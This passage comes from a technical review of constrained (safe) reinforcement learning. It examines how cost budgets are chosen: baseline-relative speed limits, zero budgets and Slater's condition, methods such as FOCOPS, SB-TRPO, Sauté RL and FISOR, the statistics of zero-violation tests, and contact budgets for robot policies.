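They also count wins, where a win is the highest reward among the methods that kept cost below 25. Across all three difficulty levels, unconstrained PPO has two wins. PPO with a multiplier also has two, although it met the budget on 96 percent of the tasks. Both of unconstrained PPO's wins came on tasks where it met the budget without a cost constraint in training. These counts ignore the size of a violation, so FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 on Point Goal at Level 1 counts as a failure just as PPO's 1,153 on Humanoid Velocity does.

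Averaging the costs themselves can hide violations, because low costs on some tasks offset high costs on others. Ji and colleagues compared software implementations of the same algorithms on four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. Their score divided average reward, relative to PPO's, by average cost, relative to the limit. Their version of CPO had costs of 1.10 to 1.75 times the limit on the four navigation tasks, but averaged about half the limit on the velocity tasks. Its average over all ten tasks was 0.90 times the limit, so it appeared to comply even though it exceeded the limit on every navigation task.

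Percentage reductions in cost are also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues report that adding a multiplier to PPO reduced cost by 98 percent on the velocity tasks and reward by 45 percent. But PPO alone had an average cost of nearly 30 times the limit of 25 on those tasks, so any method that just met the limit on each of them would have reduced cost by about 97 percent. On PointGoal1, just meeting the same limit would reduce cost by 48 percent. A reader could mistake the larger reduction for evidence of a much better safety method, although the robot's final cost would be 25 in both cases.

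Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by printing the baseline's cost beside the budget for every task and excluding tasks where the budget is not binding from any safety score. Setting every budget at the same share of the baseline's cost would make the budgets equally strict, but it would not make the robots equally safe. With budgets set at half of PPO's cost, the point robot could spend 24 steps per episode in hazards, and the HalfCheetah could spend more than 450 steps above its speed threshold.

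## How are limits derived from what an unconstrained robot does?

One way to fit a limit to each robot is to train the robot on reward alone, measure what it does, and set the limit at a fraction of that measurement. The robot trained on reward alone therefore exceeds the limit, which avoids the problem that a budget of 25 shared across robots can be too loose to constrain some of them. Researchers have used this method mainly to limit the speed of running robots, either by using the fraction as the budget or by using it to define which steps count as unsafe.

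### Half of PPO's speed as the budget

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS), Zhang, Vuong and Ross made the cost of each step equal to the robot's speed, which is |vₓ| for a robot that moves along a line and √(vₓ² + v_y²) for one that moves on a plane. They trained PPO without a constraint for a million samples, or time steps of experience, and set each robot's budget at 50 percent of the speed it reached. They give no reason for choosing half. They may have used a million samples to match the length of the constrained runs, since their tests of FOCOPS's settings also lasted a million.

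The algorithm adds up cost with a discount factor of 0.99, so the weights sum to about 100, and dividing a budget by 100 gives the average speed it allows. The Ant's budget of 103.12 therefore allows about 1.03 metres per second. Without discounting, it would allow only 0.1 m/s over 1,000 steps. Results on HalfCheetah support this calculation, because that robot's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. FOCOPS got a total reward of 1,612 on it, or about 1.6 per step. That is close to the 1.52 m/s that a discounted budget of 151.99 allows, and about ten times what an undiscounted one would allow.

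| Robot | Budget | Average speed allowed (m/s) | Baseline's average speed (m/s) | Final cost with FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 152.36 |
| Ant | 103.12 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 102.75 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 81.84 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 81.27 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 25.29 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 18.63 |

The two speed columns assume that every episode runs to full length. If a baseline robot fell over early, its speed while upright was higher than the table shows.

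The largest budget is more than seven times the smallest, so the rule adapts to the robot. A single limit of 1 m/s would have had no effect on the swimmer and would have severely restricted the HalfCheetah. The final costs are within about 1 percent of the budget for four of the six robots, so Zhang and colleagues more or less chose how fast these robots would run when they chose the baseline and the fraction.

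Using 25 percent instead of 50 would have given the Ant a budget of 51.56, and using 75 percent would have given it 154.68. FOCOPS also learned to satisfy the limits at 25 and 75 percent, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the competing methods at those fractions, so we can't tell whether FOCOPS's lead depends on the 50 percent limit.

Discounting gives late steps so little weight that an Ant could stand still for 200 steps, run at 7.7 m/s for the remaining 800, and still meet its budget, even though the budget came from a baseline that averaged about 2 m/s. The trained robots show no sign of having done anything like this. HalfCheetah's undiscounted reward implies about the same speed over the whole episode as its discounted cost does.

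Some algorithms would also hold a robot below the chosen fraction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, propose a penalty that begins before cost reaches the limit. Except very close to the limit, its weight on cost is

1 / (τ × (d − cost))

where τ is a constant, so the penalty grows as the remaining margin shrinks. If reward pulled equally hard on two robots, both would stop the same distance below their limits in absolute terms. With the budgets in the table, a margin of 5 would leave the Ant at about 48 percent of its baseline's cost and the humanoid at about 38 percent, even though the rule was 50 percent for both.

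### Half speed as the definition of unsafe

The velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium use the same six kinds of robot but count cost differently. In the appendix to their paper, Ji and colleagues define the cost of a step as 1 if the robot's speed is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A separate budget of 25 limits the number of steps above the threshold. The main text instead describes the cost as the speed itself, as in the FOCOPS experiments, but the results fit the appendix. PPO earned a reward of 7,014 with the HalfCheetah, so the robot averaged at least 7 m/s over 1,000 steps. If the cost were the speed itself, it would have totaled at least 7,000, but the reported cost was 933.

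The paper gives neither the threshold speeds nor the rule used to set them, and refers readers to online documentation for detailed task specifications. Its results suggest that the HalfCheetah's threshold is a little under half of PPO's speed. PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of 3,025 at zero cost, so it averaged at least 3 m/s without ever crossing the threshold, which must therefore be at least that high. None of the eight constrained algorithms earned more than 48 percent of PPO's reward. Tomilin and colleagues, whose velocity tasks in CRAX derive from this paper's, do state that they set the threshold relative to the speed that an unconstrained robot with the same body reaches.

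Suppose an unconstrained Ant runs at 5.2 m/s. The speed threshold is half of that, 2.6 m/s, and the budget allows the Ant to exceed it for up to 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. The table compares this constraint with a limit of 2.6 m/s on average speed, which is the FOCOPS approach without the discounting.

| The Ant's behaviour | Steps above 2.6 m/s | Within 25 steps? | Average speed (m/s) | Within 2.6 on average? |
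|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2.5 m/s | 0 | Yes | 2.50 | Yes |
| Steady 2.7 m/s | 1,000 | No | 2.70 | No |
| 2.5 m/s, with 25 steps at 5.2 m/s | 25 | Yes | 2.57 | Yes |
| Still for 500 steps, then 5 m/s | 500 | No | 2.50 | Yes |

The threshold version better detects the last robot, which offsets a long sprint by standing still. But it treats 2.7 m/s and 5.2 m/s as equally unsafe, so a robot moving at a steady 2.7 m/s appears extremely unsafe even though it is only 4 percent over the threshold.

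In this arrangement, how far the robot can travel depends almost entirely on the threshold. An Ant that used its whole budget by running 25 steps at 5.2 m/s and the rest at 2.6 m/s would cover only 2.5 percent more ground than one that never crossed the threshold. With a budget of 5, the gain would be 0.5 percent. But lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 percent of the baseline's speed would slow the robot by a fifth.

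The results for the real Ant task show the same thing. TRPO with a multiplier had a cost of 3.6 and a reward of 3,157. Another constrained algorithm, CUP, had a cost of 23.6, more than six times as high, and a reward of 3,297, which is 4 percent higher. So using this budget of 25 instead of the limit of 5 per 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues state for their own velocity tasks probably has little effect on how far the robots run, but it could greatly affect which algorithms pass. All eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested on the Ant had costs below 25, but only one had a cost below 5, though they were all trained with a budget of 25 and not a lower one.

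It also complicates using the baseline's cost to measure strictness. PPO's cost on the Ant was 944, so a budget of 25 allows 2.6 percent of it. The FOCOPS budget allows 50 percent of the baseline's cost, which makes it look about 19 times as lenient. But if the Ant's threshold is also near half of PPO's speed, both constraints require the robot to run about half as fast. Cost ratios are comparable only between experiments that define cost the same way.

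Thresholds like these are attractive partly because they seem to make tasks similarly demanding. With a budget of 25 throughout, PPO with a multiplier earned between 44 and 72 percent of PPO's reward on the six velocity tasks, but between less than zero and 98 percent on the 20 navigation tasks for which Ji and colleagues report the same comparison. They attribute the greater variation in navigation to its randomness, which is surely part of the explanation, since the running robots face no shuffled obstacles. They also found that the algorithms differed very little in reward on the velocity tasks, so these tasks were not good for ranking methods, even though they were similarly demanding.

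### A faster baseline earns a looser limit

The main weakness of the method is that the limit depends on how good the baseline is. On HalfCheetah, the baseline behind the FOCOPS budget averaged about 3 m/s, while PPO in the Safety-Gymnasium experiments averaged about 7 m/s. Setting the limit at half the baseline speed would give about 1.5 m/s with the first baseline and 3.5 m/s with the second.

A HalfCheetah running steadily at 3 m/s would have incurred about twice the permitted cost in the 2020 experiments. In the 2023 experiments, PPO with a multiplier ran at about that speed and incurred no cost. The robot has four times as much kinetic energy at 3 m/s as at 1.5 m/s, so a collision with a person would be much worse. The higher speed was permitted because the unconstrained robot had learned to run faster, not because anything in its surroundings had made that speed safer.

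If researchers recalculate the limit whenever baselines improve, ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will keep loosening it. They can avoid this by measuring the baseline once and fixing the limit, which a benchmark more or less has to do to keep its results comparable. But as baselines improve, a fixed limit no longer matches the fraction it was set at. The FOCOPS limit for the HalfCheetah, for example, is 22 percent of a 7 m/s baseline rather than 50 percent. The fraction also changes if someone copies the limit into another simulator where the robot has a different top speed.

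A percentage therefore means little unless the paper states what it is a percentage of. A threshold of 2.6 m/s is 50 percent of the speed of an Ant that reaches 5.2 m/s, but 100 percent for one that reaches 2.6 m/s. It also matters whether "speed" means the robot's top speed or its average over an episode, and how long training lasted. Zhang and colleagues trained their baseline on a million samples, whereas Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps in all their experiments, so "half of what PPO reaches" could refer to performance after either amount of training.

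A weak baseline causes the opposite problem. The humanoid has the lowest budget in the FOCOPS experiments, equivalent to 0.2 m/s over a full episode, which may be due more to PPO than to the robot. When Zhang and colleagues added a multiplier to PPO, it earned a reward of 471 on the humanoid, while FOCOPS earned 4,530 under the same limit. PPO may not have learned to keep the humanoid upright after a million samples, in which case the limit was based on a robot that kept falling over.

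Zhang and colleagues note that the swimmer's initial policy broke the limit before any training. The limit was 24.52, half of the trained baseline's cost, so a million samples of training less than doubled the swimmer's measured speed. This is plausible because the cost counts backward and forward movement alike, and an untrained swimmer can incur cost by wriggling on the spot. The limit therefore required the robot to move less than it did before it had learned anything. The rule guaranteed a binding limit, but not one that matched any sensible notion of going too fast.

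Random seeds add further noise. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks and measured how uncertain the average final score was with fewer seeds. The 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent either side of the average with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. These figures are for scores rather than speeds, and some of the tasks don't involve running. But if a baseline's speed were as uncertain, a limit derived from three seeds could easily be a third too high or too low. A narrow interval is not much reassurance either, because the first few runs may happen to agree. On two of the tasks, this made the interval narrower with three seeds than with 20.

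The baseline's settings can matter even more than its seeds. One PPO setting restricts how far each update can move the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the CRAX box-pushing task, the rewards of three constrained methods built on PPO rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The same change could plausibly more than double the speed of an unconstrained baseline, and a limit derived from that speed would rise in proportion.

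This also lets researchers influence the result without appearing to choose a budget. Someone who wanted a looser limit could train the baseline for longer or tune it more carefully, and still report the limit as half the baseline's cost. Most would never do this deliberately, but a researcher who gets a disappointing result might well improve the baseline for legitimate reasons.

Publishing the baseline's measurements along with the limit would solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues list the budgets for the speed tasks but not the baseline costs, although a reader can recover them by doubling the budgets. Ji and colleagues report PPO's cost on every task, which is more than many papers do, but they omit its speed, which a reader would need to check a threshold based on it. One line giving the baseline's algorithm, training length, number of seeds, and average speed with its spread would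 let another laboratory reproduce the limit or notice that its own baseline moves at a different speed.

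## What changes when the budget is zero?

A budget set as a fraction of an unconstrained robot's cost always permits some unsafe behaviour, and it permits more as that baseline robot gets faster. Some researchers avoid choosing how much to permit by setting the budget to zero. A zero budget needs no baseline, and it is the same fraction (0%) of every robot's unconstrained cost.

A zero budget also removes most of the ambiguities that make a budget of 25 hard to interpret. Since cost is never negative, the average can be zero only if essentially every episode has zero cost, so many good episodes can't offset a few terrible ones. A discounted sum of costs is zero exactly when the undiscounted sum is, and the permitted cost per step is zero however long the episode lasts.

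### Should any unsafe steps be allowed?

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for a zero budget in *SB-TRPO*. They accept positive budgets for costs such as battery use or wear, which are tolerable in moderation. But a robot working near people must avoid collisions, and they see no meaningful sense in which some amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. In their view, a positive budget turns part of the problem's specification into a setting for researchers to tune.

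The reasons for using a small positive budget are mostly practical. A robot may start an episode in a state where it can't avoid a violation, for example if it is moving too fast to stop before a wall. No policy can then meet a budget of zero, so the constrained problem has no solution, even though hitting the wall slowly is better than hitting it at full speed. Noise can also make a zero budget impossible to meet, because many of these algorithms draw each action from a bell-shaped distribution centered on the policy's mean action, which gives every action at least a tiny probability. If some sequence of actions would take the robot into a hazard zone, its expected cost stays slightly above zero however well it has learned.

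The cost signal may also count violations that hardly matter, such as a step at the edge of a hazard zone or 1 percent over a speed threshold. A robot might have to give up a lot of reward to avoid the last few.

The argument for a budget of zero is about particular events, such as striking a person, but the budget applies to everything the cost signal records. Zero seems right if the signal records only collisions with people, but it is probably too strict if the signal also records brushing against a box. Separate signals would allow a budget of zero for hitting people and a small positive budget for touching boxes, but Safety Gym merges all its hazards into one signal.

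### The multiplier can only rise

In the earlier example, which had a budget of 25, the Lagrange multiplier rose to 0.3 and then fell to 0.275. With a budget of 0, the same three batches raise it to 0.325, 0.55 and 0.65, and it can't fall below 0.65 for the rest of training. The multiplier is in effect a running total of every violation so far, including those from before the robot had learned anything.

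In theory, a multiplier that is larger than necessary does no harm at d = 0. If a penalty of 2 per unsafe step makes the best cost-free policy better than every other policy, then so does a penalty of 3 or 3,000, because a cost-free policy never incurs it. In practice, the algorithm works from noisy estimates, and a large penalty can outweigh the reward before the robot has found a safe way to earn any. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the results become very sensitive to the multiplier's initial value. The robot may stay unsafe if that value is small or overcautious if it is large.

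A budget of zero also violates Slater's condition, which the theory behind these methods usually assumes. The condition requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Standing still in a safe place satisfies it when the budget is 25, but no policy can when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses the condition to prove that the contest between policy and multiplier has the same best reward as the original constrained problem. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020) uses it to show that the set of suitable multipliers is bounded. And *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) derives an explicit bound, which in terms of cost is

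best multiplier ≤ (reward of the best permitted policy − reward of a strictly safe policy) / (d − cost of the strictly safe policy)

Suppose that standing still has no cost and earns 10 less reward than the best permitted policy. The bound is this gap divided by the budget. If the gap stays the same, the bound is 0.4 for a budget of 25, 10 for a budget of 1 and 100 for a budget of 0.1. For a budget of 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

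The failure of Slater's condition doesn't prove that the multiplier must go to infinity, because the condition is sufficient for a finite multiplier but not necessary. Whether a finite multiplier is enough depends partly on the cost signal. For example, if moving x centimetres into a hazard zone earns x extra reward and has a cost of x², much like the cost in the Walker Pathway task, a robot with multiplier λ gains x − λx², which is largest when x = 1/(2λ). A multiplier of 10 leaves an incursion of 0.05 centimetres and a multiplier of 100 leaves 0.005, so no finite multiplier eliminates the incursion. If every incursion instead has a cost of at least 1, any multiplier larger than the extra reward from the incursion is enough.

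Many scores divide cost by the budget, so they are undefined when the budget is zero. Ji and colleagues, for example, report PPO's cost as a multiple of the budget. Researchers who choose a budget of zero need another measure, such as the share of episodes with no cost.

### Ten algorithms with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues use this measure, which they call safety probability, to test their algorithm, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation). SB-TRPO has no multiplier or budget. At each update, it calculates two small changes to the policy, one that would reduce cost as much as possible and one that would increase reward as much as possible. It then blends them, using as much of the reward change as it can while still achieving a fixed fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction.

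Wagner and colleagues set β at 0.75. If the safety change would remove 8 unsafe steps per episode and the reward change would add 2, the blend has to remove 6 (0.75 × 8). It is therefore 80 percent safety change and 20 percent reward change, since 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.

When CPO can't meet its limit within one update, it ignores reward and uses the whole update to reduce cost, which corresponds to β = 1. With a limit of zero, it can spend much of its training this way. Wagner and colleagues give a small example of how this goes wrong, which in robot terms is like having the reward at the end of a corridor where the robot still sometimes bumps into the wall. The quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering the corridor, so the robot never learns to walk down it safely. SB-TRPO has part of each update left over, which it can use to fix the bumping. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for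 problems with finitely many states and exact calculations, SB-TRPO converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

SB-TRPO was compared with ten existing algorithms, each with its cost limit set to 0. The experiments covered seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the hardest level for navigation, and used 20 million training steps and five seeds. The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO.

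| Task | SB-TRPO reward | SB-TRPO cost | SB-TRPO episodes without cost | CPO reward | CPO cost | CPO episodes without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Point Push | 0.43 | 8.0 | 79% | −1.6 | 5.8 | 77% |
| Car Push | 0.53 | 14 | 71% | −1.4 | 4.2 | 93% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | −0.89 | 13 | 82% |
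| Hopper velocity | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% | 880 | 0 | 100% |
| Swimmer velocity | 49 | 0.87 | 98% | −3.8 | 0.016 | 99% |

A negative reward on the goal tasks means the robot tended to move away from the goal. On Car Circle, where the robot should circle inside a boundary, CPO's car was safe because it barely attempted the task. Videos show it driving back and forth near the centre.

SB-TRPO did much better at combining safety with useful behaviour, but its cost was not close to zero on the harder tasks. On Point Goal, its average cost was 18 and 32 percent of its episodes included a violation, so those episodes had an average cost of about 56 (18 / 0.32). The same policy would comfortably meet a budget of 25. No algorithm had more than 89 percent of episodes without cost on either goal task. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the algorithms, and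 they recommend adding separate safeguards when the robot is deployed.

SB-TRPO also did not perform best on every task. On Hopper, CPO matched it, and FOCOPS earned a reward of 970 with a safety probability that also rounds to 100 percent. On Swimmer, the P3O algorithm earned about twice as much reward as SB-TRPO with a lower average cost (0.22 against 0.87), but 12 percent of its episodes included a violation, compared with 2 percent for SB-TRPO.

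### Was the comparison fair?

The existing algorithms were at a disadvantage. Wagner and colleagues ran them with the default settings of the SafePO library, whose developers published their benchmark results with a limit of 25. For their own method, SB-TRPO, they chose β after trying values between 0.6 and 0.9. They describe this search as light, and SB-TRPO works reasonably well across the range, but they did no similar search for the other algorithms at a limit of zero. A multiplier that can only rise probably needs a different initial value and learning rate from one that can also fall.

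In a second experiment, four of the existing algorithms had a limit of 15. The table shows results for three of them on two tasks. "Safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as 0.

| Algorithm and limit | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without cost | Swimmer: safe reward | Swimmer: episodes without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO, no limit | 1.6 | 68% | 48 | 98% |
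| CPO, 0 | −1.3 | 86% | −3.8 | 99% |
| CPO, 15 | 0.29 | 69% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| RCPO, 0 | −0.01 | 85% | 7.0 | 67% |
| RCPO, 15 | 1.0 | 71% | 0 | 0% |
| C-TRPO, 0 | −2.2 | 88% | −18 | 97% |
| C-TRPO, 15 | 1.2 | 66% | 0.05 | 0.9% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the looser limit makes the existing algorithms less safe without a comparable gain in reward. This is clearly right for Swimmer, where the robots exceeded the speed threshold in nearly every episode once they had an allowance. It is less clear for Point Goal, where RCPO, which uses a multiplier, and C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, came close to SB-TRPO on both measures with a limit of 15. The differences in safe reward are within the reported variation of ±0.5 for each algorithm. On this task, much of SB-TRPO's advantage may come from running the other algorithms with a limit of zero.

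A fairer comparison would let each existing algorithm search over its limit and multiplier settings, and judge all of them by safe reward and episodes without cost. Limits of 1 or 5 might work better than 0 or 15. The experiment is still useful to anyone who wants zero violations and plans to set the limit to 0 in existing software, because it shows that this often produces a robot that does very little. It doesn't show how safe the same algorithms could be with more careful tuning.

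Safety rises and reward falls almost linearly as β increases, so the researchers still had to choose a trade-off between them. They replaced a budget counted in unsafe steps with a fraction that does not correspond directly to an amount of harm.

### Changing the cost signal or the task

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on Safety Gym tasks. With a cost limit of 0.5, both algorithms brought the average cost down to about 0.5, but with a limit of 0, the average cost stayed above zero for both even after training had settled. Cost in the hazard tasks was the robot's depth inside a hazard zone, not the number of unsafe steps.

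The next experiments used limits below zero, which no policy can satisfy. CPO reached nearly zero cost with a limit of −0.1 and exactly zero with −1, but its reward fell sharply. PPO with a multiplier behaved much as it had with a limit of 0.

He and colleagues concluded that the cost signal mattered more than the limit. A signal that stays at zero until the robot enters a hazard gives no warning, so they added a second cost, which a neural network with only 41 parameters calculated from the robot's hazard sensors. They found the parameters through an evolutionary search. In each generation, they trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidate networks and measured the remaining violations. They kept the best 10 percent and altered them at random to produce the next generation. Once enough candidates had reached zero violations, they chose among those by reward.

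The winning network added cost in a band around each hazard, much like a safety margin. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero measured violations on the original task, on three variations of it and with a wheeled car, though with somewhat less reward. With the four-legged robot, only PPO with a multiplier reached zero, because CPO learned nothing useful with or without the extra cost. A hand-made margin three times the usual size also eliminated violations, but with much less reward.

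Neither algorithm reduced the combined cost to its limit of zero. The robots kept entering the extra band but stayed out of the hazards, so the cost that mattered was still zero. The width of the band provided the protection that people might expect from a zero budget.

Other researchers changed the task. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different team from Zhang, Vuong and Ross, compared algorithms that aim for no violations at all. They replaced the layout of Safety Gym's point-goal task with eight hazards of radius 0.3 metres, following an earlier paper, because the original was "not designed for zero-cost tasks". They don't explain what made it unsuitable. If some random layouts left the robot no safe route, the change was reasonable, because no policy could have reached the goal there without a violation.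 But zero cost on the new layout is little evidence of how an algorithm would perform on the original.

Even on the new layout, the four existing methods tested were unsafe on 1.8 to 5.2 percent of steps. The one with an ordinary multiplier was unsafe on 2.47 percent, which would just meet a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. In a separate pole-balancing test with a budget of d = 0, CPO and two multiplier-based algorithms failed to improve and still had some cost.

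In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 rather than exactly zero. The limit applied to the estimated future cost, discounted by 0.99 per step, in every state the robot visits. A violation that is sure to happen 229 steps ahead has a discounted cost just above 0.1 (0.99²²⁹), so the limit rules out any violation that is sure to happen up to that point. When the robot's actions have predictable results, 0.1 is therefore almost as strict as zero, but it leaves room for errors in the estimate. When results are random, the limit is much looser, because a 10 percent chance of a violation on the next step satisfies it.

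### Methods that do more than limit an average

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the budget to every episode instead of to the average across episodes. Sootla and colleagues argue that a 0.99 probability of landing a plane safely may not be enough, and that an average constraint can't express this. They add the remaining budget to what the policy observes at each step. An episode starts with the full budget, and each cost reduces it. Once the budget runs out, the robot receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of its usual reward. The robot can therefore learn to be more careful when it has used most of its budget.

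The method of Sootla and colleagues aims to satisfy its constraint with probability one, but it is not a zero-violation method, because the constraint allows a lot of cost. The budgets were 10 for a reaching arm, 20 for a Safety Gym task, 30 for swinging up a pendulum, and 40 for balancing a double pendulum, with some further tests at 60 and 80. Sootla and colleagues say they chose the budget to match the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. A constraint on average cost is hardly binding at that level. As expected, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier, which constrain only the average, often exceeded the budget in individual episodes, while the new method rarely did.

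Sootla and colleagues' code can't run with a budget of zero, because it divides each cost by the budget so that the remaining budget starts at 1. Their theory doesn't include this division, but with a budget of zero, the remaining budget would stay at 0 until the first violation, so tracking it would add no useful information before then. The method would then amount to a heavy penalty after the first mistake. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

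*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses unavoidable violations. Its method, FISOR, learns only from recorded data. It separates feasible states, from which some policy can avoid all future violations, from infeasible states, from which no policy can. A car that needs eight metres to stop but is five metres from a wall is in an infeasible state, although it hasn't hit anything yet. In feasible states, FISOR maximises reward using only actions that keep the robot in feasible states. In infeasible states, it minimises the coming violation regardless of reward.

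FISOR uses reachability analysis, a method from control theory, to tell feasible states from infeasible ones. It estimates the worst value that a safety measure will reach in future, where the measure is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise. A safe state can have a value well below zero, so a small error doesn't change its classification unless it is close to the boundary. Testing whether a state's lowest possible future cost is exactly 0 would make nearly every state look infeasible, because a neural network's estimate is almost never exactly 0.

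Both parts of the method seem to matter. When Zheng and colleagues removed the instructions for infeasible states, average cost on one car-and-goal task rose from 8.3 to 40 per episode. When they used estimated future cost to find the feasible states, the robot became so cautious on most of eight other tasks that it earned little or no reward.

FISOR aims for zero violations, but its evaluation uses a cost limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. Zheng and colleagues present these as stringent limits that imitate safety-critical applications. FISOR was the only method to stay below the limit on all 26 tasks, but its measured cost rounded to zero on only seven, and on one of the car-pushing tasks it was 8.9 per episode. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) also gives a theoretical reason not to expect a guarantee, by constructing problems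 in which Slater's condition fails and no method that learns from another policy's data can be sure of meeting the limit exactly.

### No violations in 100 test episodes

Even when the measured cost is exactly zero, the true cost may not be. Suppose that a robot has a violation in a fraction p of episodes, and that episodes are independent. The probability of seeing no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test at 95 percent confidence, we set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

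p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 episodes, the formula gives 0.0295, or about 3 percent. For large n, it is close to 3/n. A robot with a true rate of 3 percent would pass the 100-episode test about 5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 percent would pass 37 percent of the time.

| Test episodes without a violation | Highest violation rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
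| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If the robot completes 100 episodes a day, a 3 percent violation rate means three violations a day. That might be tolerable if a violation is a brush against a box, but not if it is a collision with a person. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a violation. At 20 seconds per episode, one robot would have to run continuously for nearly two years.

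Sootla and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes in most experiments. Where they report that every episode stayed within budget, the policy could still exceed it in up to 3 percent of episodes. Zheng and colleagues used 20 episodes for each of three seeds. Where their table shows zero cost, the three policies could still incur cost in nearly 5 percent of episodes on average, based on all 60 episodes, and any one policy could do so in about 14 percent, based on its 20.

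The evidence is even weaker when a policy is chosen because it passed. If a researcher tests 20 policies that each have a true violation rate of 3 percent per episode, about one of them should complete 100 episodes without a violation. Reporting only that policy would make it look safer than the rest, so the researcher should test it again on new episodes.

Training has the same problem, because an algorithm can only learn from violations that occur. Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps between updates, or 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that fails in 1 percent of episodes would have no violations in about 82 percent of those batches. Most updates would then contain no information about how to prevent the remaining failures, whatever the budget.

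## How are budgets chosen for physical robots and language-driven robot policies?

Of the three studies in this section that set budgets, only one gives a reason for its choice, and none bases the budget on the harm that a violation would do. We might expect researchers to justify budgets more carefully for physical robots than for simulated ones. A simulated robot can hit things in 3 percent of its episodes without damaging anything, but a physical robot may break something or injure someone each time.

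### Limits from a data sheet

A constraint on a physical robot often involves two numbers, a threshold that defines an unsafe time step and a budget that limits how many unsafe steps are allowed. Suppose a manufacturer rates a joint for 40 newton-metres of torque, and each time step above 40 has a cost of 1. The rating is then the threshold, like the speed threshold in the running tasks, and the budget still has to be chosen.

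An engineer can look up a component's rated limit, but usually not how many time steps the robot may spend above it. If the robot must never exceed the rating, the budget should be zero. A researcher who takes a limit of 40 from the data sheet and then allows 25 steps above it has a source for the limit but not for the budget. Many electric motors have a continuous rating and a higher peak rating that they can sustain only briefly before overheating. If the data sheet gives that duration, a researcher could convert it into a number of time steps and use that as the budget.

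Controllers can also enforce many of these limits directly, which makes a budget unnecessary. For example, in *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) simulate a small wheeled robot whose policy can only command speeds up to 1 metre per second and turning rates up to 2 radians per second.

Collisions are harder to rule out, because whether an arm hits a box depends on where the box is. A data sheet can't specify how many collisions to allow. The studies below are mostly about collisions and other damaging contact, so researchers had to choose the budgets another way.

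### A budget on predicted contact

All three studies train vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot actions. Of these, only *SafeDojo* (2026) reports success and contact rates on a physical robot.

SafeDojo trains a policy for a Franka robot arm inside a video model, so the arm doesn't have to learn from real collisions. For each instruction and starting image, the policy proposes 16 sequences of actions, and the video model predicts what the camera would see. One network then scores progress on the task, and another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step. The second network learned from simulated episodes, half of which contained a collision.

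*SafeDojo* defines the cost of a sequence as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities and sets the budget to d = 0.2. It gives no reason for this number.

If the network's predictions are always 0 or 1, a sequence with three contact steps has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget of 0.2. A sequence with four has a cost of 0.25, which exceeds it. Since the constraint applies to the average, the robot could also avoid contact in four sequences out of five and press against the obstacle throughout the fifth. Contact for 16 steps has the maximum cost of 1, so contact for 200 steps has the same cost.

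The amount of contact the budget allows also depends on the number of steps averaged, which is 16 here. Averaging over 32 steps would halve the cost of a three-step contact, so the same budget of 0.2 would allow six contact steps instead of three.

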